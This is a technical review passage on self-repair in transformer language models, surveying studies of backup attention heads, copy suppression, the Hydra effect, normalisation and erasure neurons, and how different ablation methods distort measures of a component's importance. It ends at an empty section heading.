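Most types of head in the circuit have several copies. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. *MURANO* found a slight increase, from 3.484 to 3.520.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching in the ablated model to see which heads were now producing the answer. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. They chose eight that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like the original name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to one of the mentions of "John". Both negative heads also suppressed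 "Mary" less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to promote it.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the heads' direct effects change. They used prompts from a single template and zero-ablated the name movers instead of mean-ablating them.

| Direct effect on the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
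| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| **Actual logit difference** | **2.57** | **2.29** |

The ablation removes a direct effect of 2.52, but its total effect is a drop of only 0.28. The eight backups offset 1.11 of the loss, and the other heads, including the two negative ones, offset 1.16. The values for the heads do not add up exactly to the last row because other components also contribute.

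Gong and colleagues also tested whether the logit difference depends on the backups changing their outputs. They ablated the name movers again, but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This was only about half of what the backups had added, presumably because other components compensated in turn.

Wang and colleagues guessed, without testing this, that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Another possibility is that the backups are ordinary name movers that happen to act only as backups in this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the backup heads moved names on more general text without any ablation. They also moved names when given the residual stream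 that the name movers normally receive.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained why the negative heads relax. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly does one thing, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that a word from the text will appear again. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
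2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then compared the result with mean-ablating the head's direct effect:

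effect explained = 1 − (change in output with only copy suppression left) / (change in output with the head ablated)

Here McDougall and colleagues measured the change in output as KL divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on general text, so the negative heads are not specific to sentences about Mary and John.

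In those sentences, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it by a smaller amount. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1, for a net contribution of 2. Ablating the name movers removes the 3, but it also leaves the negative heads with nothing to suppress, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 3. This self-repair doesn't require any head to take over the name movers' role.

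McDougall and colleagues calculated each head's share of the self-repair. If x is a later head's direct effect in the intact model and y is its direct effect after the ablation, its share is

(y − x) / Σ(y − x)

where the sum runs over all the components after the name movers. The two negative heads together account for 39%. They provide less than half of the compensation, even in the task where researchers first noticed it.

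Backup heads account for much of the rest. When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less to it. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more.

It is less clear what the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and found that most backups hardly changed, so the signal must be in some other part of the output. Ahmad and colleagues question whether heads in this circuit switch on at all, since the seven that fit their account were counterweights already active in the intact model.

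McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. So dropout isn't necessary for the part of self-repair that comes from copy suppression, although it may still have contributed to the backup heads.

### Interactions between heads

If the backups compensate for the name movers, ablating both groups together should do more damage than we would expect from ablating each separately. Gong and colleagues compared joint and separate ablation. The figures are drops from the intact model's logit difference of 2.57.

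| Heads ablated | Sum of the drops from ablating each head alone | Drop from ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint effect is roughly equal to that sum. An experimenter who tested only one head, or even one group, at a time would conclude that name moving hardly matters.

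Even the joint ablation leaves about half of the logit difference, and the model still gets 71.4% of the prompts right. Either other heads can also supply the name or the list of eight documented backups is incomplete.

An interaction term measures how far a joint effect departs from the sum of the separate ones. For two heads, A and B, it is

I(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Suppose ablating A lowers the logit difference by 0.10, ablating B lowers it by 0.05, and ablating both lowers it by 0.60. If the effects simply added together, ablating both would lower it by 0.15. The interaction is the excess over that sum, 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. B is therefore more important once A has been ablated. Ablating B then lowers the logit difference by 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, which is B's original effect of 0.05 plus the interaction of 0.45.

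With three name movers, a candidate backup can interact with each one, each pair and all three together, which makes seven interaction terms. Gong and colleagues prove that removing all three name movers changes the candidate's effect by exactly the sum of these terms. An experimenter who already knows which heads to remove first can therefore measure the sum without testing every combination.

### Scoring a head by how much its effect grows

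Gong and colleagues turned this into a method for finding backups, which they call conditional co-ablation. Let z be the model's logits for the whole vocabulary, with a subscript for whatever has been ablated, and let S be the set of primary heads, here the three name movers. For each candidate head u, the method measures two effects:

δ(u) = z₀ − z_u, with the primary heads present

δ(u | S) = z_S − z_{S and u}, with the primary heads already ablated

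The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither E nor the model's probabilities. The calculation does not use the correct answer.

A dormant backup scores high because its effect is small before the primary heads are removed and larger afterwards. An irrelevant head scores about zero because it has little effect in either case. A head that is equally important in both cases also scores about zero, because its earlier effect is subtracted from its later one.

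#### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. They do so by constructing a network in which the two look identical. Its logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

where w is the change in logits that produces the right answer. The value q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are ablated. The backup's activation, b, is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the backup is ablated. A second head, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula at all.

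With the primary heads present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Neither ablating b or n nor slightly changing either activation affects the output. The two heads also have the same activation, so any score based only on these three measurements gives them the same result. After the primary heads are ablated, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. The backup then supplies the whole answer, so ablating it removes the answer, while ablating n still has no effect.

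The proof shows only that the problem can occur. Real backups are rarely completely dormant, and the eight in GPT-2 small contribute 0.57 to the logit difference even in the intact model. The proof also covers only measurements of one component at a time, so comparing heads with each other in the intact model might still reveal the backups.

#### Finding the known backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how high the eight documented backups placed. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

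| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of importance in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after ablation. Taking the same difference with the gradient-based estimate raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.938. But an experimenter can find the backups almost as well without ablating anything, by looking for heads that tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers (last row). This result is consistent with the proof, since the method compares heads instead of measuring each one alone.

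An AUC of 0.941 also makes the method look more precise than it is, because with only eight backups among 141 heads, ranking a few other heads near the top hardly lowers the score. The eight highest-scoring heads include only four of the documented backups, and the top 20 include six.

The labels are imperfect because Wang and colleagues chose the backups using an arbitrary threshold and a procedure that also removed the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone, using heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation ranked the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations, so its success does not depend entirely on how Wang and colleagues chose their labels.

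The late backup heads become more important in response to the loss of the name movers in particular, not after just any sufficiently disruptive ablation. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in their depth, the damage they caused and how far they shifted the output. Ablating these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than chance.

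#### Completing the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed a test of whether a list of heads is complete. If the listed heads explain the behaviour, removing some of them should have the same effect on the circuit running alone as on the whole model. Their 26-head circuit preserved 87% of the original logit difference when they ablated everything else. But when they searched for subsets that fail the test, they found some whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart. The circuit evidently omits some of what the model can do when some of its heads are removed.

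Gong and colleagues used a narrower version, in which they removed only the name movers and measured incompleteness as the difference between the resulting drop in the circuit and the drop in the whole model. Incompleteness was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight heads with the highest conditional co-ablation scores reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The documented circuit had an incompleteness of 0.30.

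However, a low incompleteness score does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, even though just one of the top eight heads was a documented backup. Gong and colleagues therefore also ablated each selection together with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with that from ablating the documented backups. The average error was 0.99 for the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, 1.71 for those chosen by their effect after removal and 1.24 for random heads. Even the smallest error, 0.99, is large relative to the intact logit difference of 2.57.

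#### Other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test. They gave repeating sequences of random tokens to eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Induction heads help a model continue such a sequence by finding what came next the first time. Gong and colleagues ablated the four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads that scored highest on conditional co-ablation.

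In all eight models, ablating the four heads with the ten candidate backups did more damage than ablating them with ten random heads. The ratio ranged from 1.9 to 22.5 and averaged 6.7 across the families. But when the ten heads were chosen by the best gradient-based score, computed in the intact model, the ratio averaged 6.9. Any set of important heads would do well on this test, including heads that were already important before the ablation, so the result is weak evidence that the ten heads are backups.

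In a second experiment, Gong and colleagues tested compensation more directly, though only in GPT-2 small. They ablated four groups of heads on three kinds of prompt each and measured how much performance fell when each remaining head could not respond to the ablation. The scores correlated positively with this drop in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Conditional co-ablation also needs the experimenter to supply the primary heads. Wang and colleagues had already identified them in GPT-2 small, and supplying just one of the three name movers was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.74. In a less familiar circuit, the experimenter would first have to find the primary heads by other means. Single ablations can miss primary heads too, because the backups compensate when one is ablated.

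## Compensation across whole models: Chinchilla 7B and Pythia

McGrath and colleagues found compensation similar to that of backup heads in a much larger model completing factual statements, which suggests that such compensation isn't limited to one small model and one type of sentence. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They tested Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 prompts from the CounterFact collection, which Geva and colleagues also used. One prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball".

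### A total effect smaller than the direct effect

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of every attention layer and MLP at the last position in two ways. To find a layer's direct effect, they multiplied its output by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits and read off the value for the model's top prediction. To find its total effect, they used resample ablation and recorded the change in the same logit, averaging over 15 alternative prompts because the result varied considerably between replacements.

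For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except near the end of the network. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes whatever it adds to the logit and also deprives later layers of information they may need.

To see why, they recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 added substantially more to the answer's logit, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many later MLPs had been lowering that logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

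### Adding more and subtracting less

In McGrath and colleagues' self-repair toy model, y = x + f and f replaces x only when x is missing, much as a later layer can add more after an ablation. In their erasure version, f is always −x, so it subtracts less once x is gone. With an input of 1, the values are:

| Toy function | Intact | x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | x = 1, f = 0, y = 1 | x = 0, f = 1, y = 1 |
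| Erasure | x = 1, f = −1, y = 0 | x = 0, f = 0, y = 0 |

In both rows f rises by 1, which exactly offsets the loss of x, so the total effect is zero. An experimenter who looked only at the change in f could not tell the two cases apart. In the intact model, however, f does nothing in the first case and cancels x in the second. Attention layer 20 behaves more like the self-repair function and the late MLPs more like the erasure function, although real MLPs cancel only part of what earlier layers add.

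McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in all later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect they had removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer contributed 2 logits, ablating it would lower the logit by about 0.6. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a straight line fitted across the prompts explained 92% of the variance in the later changes. However, the slope of the fitted line was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the later changes did not fully restore the output.

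Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct effect to restore. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate.

In the earlier layers, changes in attention accounted for a considerable part of the compensation. MLPs mattered much more by layer 22, and at layer 23 they accounted for almost all of it. The most predictable compensation in the model therefore came from MLPs subtracting less. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the name "Hydra effect" does not fit perfectly, since the total effect still decreases on average and sometimes only one head grows in importance.

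The experiment also followed only one logit at one position. Layer 18 may supply information that later components use for other purposes, and McGrath and colleagues do not determine whether layer 20 replaces that information too.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads on text from The Pile, a large and varied training dataset. They used models from the GPT-2 and Llama families and from Pythia, a set of open models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Each head matters for relatively few tokens, so their main comparison used the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect.

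They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it removes that contribution, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.7, the result is −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, because later components have made the damage worse.

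Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in all three families. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating these heads still caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit. The amount of repair for a single head varied greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, changes later in the model sometimes restored very little of what a head had contributed and sometimes more than all of it, so removing a helpful head could improve the prediction. Head 20.14 had a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but that effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit when the head was ablated.

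Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues dispute this based on their dose experiments. Incomplete repair is better than complete repair for researchers trying to find a circuit, because the few heads that matter far more than the rest will usually stand out even if ablation underestimates their importance by half. Heads of middling importance are easier to misclassify.

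### Repair through normalisation

Some heads that showed self-repair were in the last layer of a Pythia model. Pythia models run the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a last-layer head. The only later step that can respond is the final normalisation, which divides the stream vector by a scale factor proportional to its length before the model computes the logits.

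A head that supports the model's prediction often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream and so makes the vector longer. When an experimenter ablates that head, the vector becomes shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the original scale factor and S′ the one after ablation, the change in the correct logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

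Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, although no other component's output has changed. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit.

Rushing and Nanda measured the scale factor for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been increasing it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

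They estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% because extreme values otherwise dominated the average. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

Normalisation does much less to preserve the answer's lead over its competitors. If the runner-up in the example has a logit of 13 and the head contributes nothing to it, then after the ablation the correct logit is 14.79 and the runner-up's is 13.26. The lead falls by 0.47, from 2 to 1.53. It would have fallen by 0.50 if the scale had stayed the same, so normalisation adds only 0.03 to the lead, compared with 0.29 to the correct logit.

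This may explain why later studies attribute less to normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between true and false answers and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, the documented backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. The other heads lost much more of their growth, so conditional co-ablation identified the backups more accurately, with an AUC of 0.983 instead of 0.941.

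### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues found that whole MLPs subtract less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda then looked for the individual neurons responsible, which they call erasure neurons. These work like the negative heads in GPT-2 small, because ablating the head they counteract leaves them with less to subtract.

Researchers ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which the final MLP compensated most. On each token, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct logit and now lowered it less. The final MLP as a whole was nearly always raising that logit, so measuring only the layer's total would not have revealed that neurons inside it were lowering it.

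A small number of neurons can account for much of the compensation. The last MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on over 40% of the tokens tested, the single most important one restored at least 10% of what head 30.8 had contributed. But which neurons mattered most varied with the text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens, so disabling a fixed handful of neurons could not prevent the compensation.

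About 60% of the neurons in the final layer changed very little. Many of the others changed slightly in opposing directions and partly cancelled out, so the contributions of the top few neurons can add up to more than the whole layer's net self-repair.

### Less compensation in larger Pythia models

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of many sizes but did not compare how well different sizes compensate for the same loss. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the sentences about Mary and John. In six Pythia models, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to cut its lead over the wrong name by roughly 0.8. They then split the compensation into three parts: counterweight heads suppressing the correct name less, changes in all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation.

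| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Restored by counterweight heads | Restored by other heads and MLPs | Restored by normalisation | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 32% |

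The three smallest models fully made up for the loss, and their lead grew slightly. The two largest restored only about a third of it. The same ablation could therefore make the heads that retrieve the name look unimportant in Pythia-410M and important in Pythia-12B, even though it removed about the same direct effect from both.

Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the decline to weaker counterweights. In the intact 410M model, the counterweight heads lower the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to relax. Weaker counterweights cannot fully explain the decline, because the counterweight heads restored nothing in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other components compensated for the entire loss.

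The larger models still respond. In the 12B model, changes in the other attention heads restored a net of only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.30. They suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel in the net figure, though they have not tested this.

The models also compensated for damage milder than ablation. Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, which leaves the heads running but makes them less accurate. The share of the lost direct effect that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

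Model size alone does not determine the amount of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% restoration in Chinchilla 7B, more than twice the figure Gupta and colleagues found for the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B. Differences in method could account for this. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and measured a single logit on factual prompts, while Gupta and colleagues ablated selected heads and measured the gap between the logits of two names. Gupta and colleagues had only one training run of each size, so some of the differences between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance.

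### Where the compensation comes from

McGrath and colleagues point out that the ability to withstand ablation looks like a waste of parameters, because nobody ablates a model's layers during ordinary use. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, but none has yet been decisively tested.

#### Dropout

Dropout cannot explain self-repair in general, because Chinchilla 7B and the Pythia models show self-repair even though they were trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

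Dropout could still increase redundancy. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained otherwise similar models with and without it. They tried to change facts in their versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. One editing method, MEND, succeeded slightly more often in the models trained without dropout, while a second, ReFT, worked equally well in both. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit. They did not ablate components or measure self-repair, but they released the models, so others could test the idea directly by ablating the same kinds of heads in both versions.

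Some newer evidence suggests that dropout may discourage one form of compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi, and the researchers tentatively link this to the use of dropout in those models. If they are right, dropout may encourage spare copies while making it harder for one layer to rely on the next to cancel part of its output. But with only two exceptions, other differences between the families could be responsible.

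#### Components that break during training

McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training itself may act as a kind of natural dropout. Training changes all of a model's weights at once, so an update that improves one component may occasionally break another. A model that could tolerate this would learn more reliably.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Attention heads that performed a function at one stage often performed it weakly or not at all later, but the models maintained their performance on the task and used the same overall method.

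Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined one such change more closely by studying how Pythia-1B learns to write "the key to the cabinets is" but "the keys to the cabinet are". The model got 99.0% of the test pairs right at step 2,000 of 143,000, and 94.8% at the end. Early in training, two attention heads carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, and later a different head did. Many of the neurons that detect the subject's number stayed the same but began to send the information through the new head.

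These findings support the premise that components change roles while behaviour stays stable, but they don't show that any component suddenly broke or that the turnover caused self-repair. One of Yao and colleagues' results fits the conjecture poorly. In most of their models, the number of neurons needed to account for half of the behaviour fell during training and then levelled off, whereas we might expect that number to rise if training built up spare copies. This evidence is indirect, because they counted neurons at the subject's position and did not measure how the model responded to losing them.

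Later training can also change how much a model compensates. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that as a model was fine-tuned on sentences like those about Mary and John, the self-repair of head 9.9, one of the original name movers, increased steadily at first and then shifted abruptly. The fine-tuning did not require the model to compensate for a missing head, so self-repair can grow as a by-product of training on the task.

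#### Iterative inference

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer refines a rough estimate of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads in different layers may be able to make the same refinement, and the first to make it leaves a signal in the stream that it has been made. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head makes the refinement instead, so compensation would require no special preparation for damage.

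Rushing and Nanda found some support for this by adding a head's output back into its own input. The more they added, the less head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed, as if it were responding to a signal that its output was already present. But other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict. They also had the impression that induction heads do not show self-repair, and they note that circuits with several specialised stages fit poorly with the idea of interchangeable layers.

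*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tabular data, treats iterative inference as compatible with specialised circuits and cites self-repair as evidence for it. This risks circularity if iterative inference is also supposed to explain self-repair. Better evidence would show later layers correcting earlier ones in an unablated model.

Patrawala and colleagues looked for such corrections in ordinary text by measuring the cosine similarity between what different layers added to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In some models, the contributions of neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. This pattern was missing from the OLMo 7B model after 5% of its training,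 began to appear by 21% and then grew stronger, so the model must have learned it. When the researchers removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often added something similar to what was missing, especially early in the network.

They interpret this as layers adding several candidate features and the next layer removing the unsuitable ones, though they did not test this directly. The results fit iterative inference but do not account for all self-repair. In Chinchilla 7B, part of the compensation for attention layer 18 came from attention layer 20, not just from the next layer. Researchers first documented self-repair in GPT-2, which has no general pattern of cancellation between neighbouring layers.

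Gupta and colleagues found a possible example of correction in the smaller Pythia models. They converted the residual stream into logits after every layer and saw the correct name's lead over the wrong name rise above its final value, then fall back. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the lead was largest at the end. They propose that counterweight heads develop to correct this overshoot, and that the heads' weaker suppression after an ablation is a side effect. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training. But Gupta and colleagues did not manipulate either one, and the overshoot disappeared when they compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens.

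## Whether compensation is switched on by the ablation or present all along

A later component could compensate for an ablation by switching on, as the name "backup head" suggests, or it could already be counteracting the ablated component and do so less after the ablation. An ordinary ablation compares the intact model with only one altered state, so it can't show whether the later component responded gradually or switched on at some point between the two states.

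Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair consists of couplings that exist before any ablation. To test this, they gradually changed an earlier signal and measured what later components contributed at each step.

### Turning a signal down by degrees

They asked four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, for example by naming the wrong owner of a company. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs, and measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong verdicts.

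In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried much of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a core neuron's activation with a chosen value v and expressed that value as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation on the current prompt, a′ is its activation on the partner prompt, and m is the midpoint between them. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, leaving it at 6 is a dose of +1, setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 its activation corresponds to the wrong verdict.

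They then examined later directions. A direction here is a neuron, or a similarly small part of an MLP or attention head, that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in varying amounts. At each dose, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core neuron had received the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive result, E, means that the direction was supporting the correct verdict. Their central claim is that E follows a straight line:

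E(dose) = own + gain × dose

For example, a direction with an own value of 0.5 and a gain of −1.5 contributes −1.0 at dose +1, 0.5 at dose 0 and 2.0 at dose −1. It opposes the correct verdict in the intact model (dose +1) and supports it at the other two doses. The ablation hasn't switched anything on, because the contribution at every dose is the own value plus the gain times the dose.

### What the four models did

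Giving the core neurons a dose of −1 removed 53% to 57% of the margin, summed over both kinds of statement. This overstates the loss from merely silencing the neurons, because the swap also supplies evidence for the wrong verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to choose later directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". Of the 81 that come after a core neuron, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. The gain was negative in 52, which they call counterweights, and positive in 16, which they call relays. Calling the second group "reinforcing directions" avoids confusion with relay tokens. The ratio of negative to positive gains may differ among directions that don't write such recognisable words.

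One counterweight in Gemma, which promotes the word "wrong", had a gain of −0.73 and own values of −0.33 on true statements and −0.10 on false ones. It therefore still opposed the correct verdict slightly at dose 0, and began to support it only when the core neurons pointed towards the wrong answer. The main example from each of the other three models also had negative own values. When the core signal is removed but not reversed, these neurons compensate only by opposing the correct verdict less.

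Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range of responses, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The predictions needed separate own values for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average. Responses levelled off beyond −1, so the line applies only between the two natural activations.

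The size of the gain was also partly predictable from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that a core neuron adds to the stream with the weights through which each later direction reads the stream. The better the two aligned, the larger the gain tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the idea that the coupling is part of the trained network. However, alignment does not show whether a direction is a counterweight or a reinforcing one, and it correlates with the direction's effect in the intact model about as well as with the gain.

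The estimate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation is based on only three neurons, but rescaling alone could not have turned opposition into support anyway. Ahmad and colleagues do not extend the figure to ordinary ablation, which is more likely than swapping in the opposite value to shorten the residual stream vector.

### Why ablation methods disagree

Every replacement value corresponds to some dose, whether or not the experimenter intended one. For the neuron with activations of 6 and 2, and an assumed average of 4.5 over the whole dataset, the doses are:

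| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | 4.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Resampled from a similar true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resampled from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

On the true statement, zero ablation removes the signal and also pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement, which would make the neuron look very important. On the false statement, it exaggerates the correct signal, so the neuron might even look harmful. The doses for the two statements always cancel, so a balanced test would hide the problem if all responses were linear. They can't cancel in an experiment on only one kind of statement. Because zero is an arbitrary choice, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

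If the dataset is balanced, mean ablation is neutral on average, but not necessarily on each prompt. If another pair had activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same mean of 4.5 would be a dose of +2.5 on the true statement, because the formula divides by a much smaller difference. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. Resampling from similar statements is about equally likely to leave the signal alone or reverse it, which helps explain why results vary so much from one replacement to the next.

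Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, find the least harmful constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the intact model's. Random replacements that ignore the input can't do better on average, because their expected damage is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than the optimal one. On the sentences about Mary and John, the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage in a conventional ablation may therefore come from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

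Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the value that lets the rest of the model perform best, so the result still includes the effect of any self-repair by later components. This suits Li and Janson's definition of importance, which is how much worse the model must perform without the component. It is less suitable for measuring how much the component contributes in the intact model.

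#### Patching in the other direction

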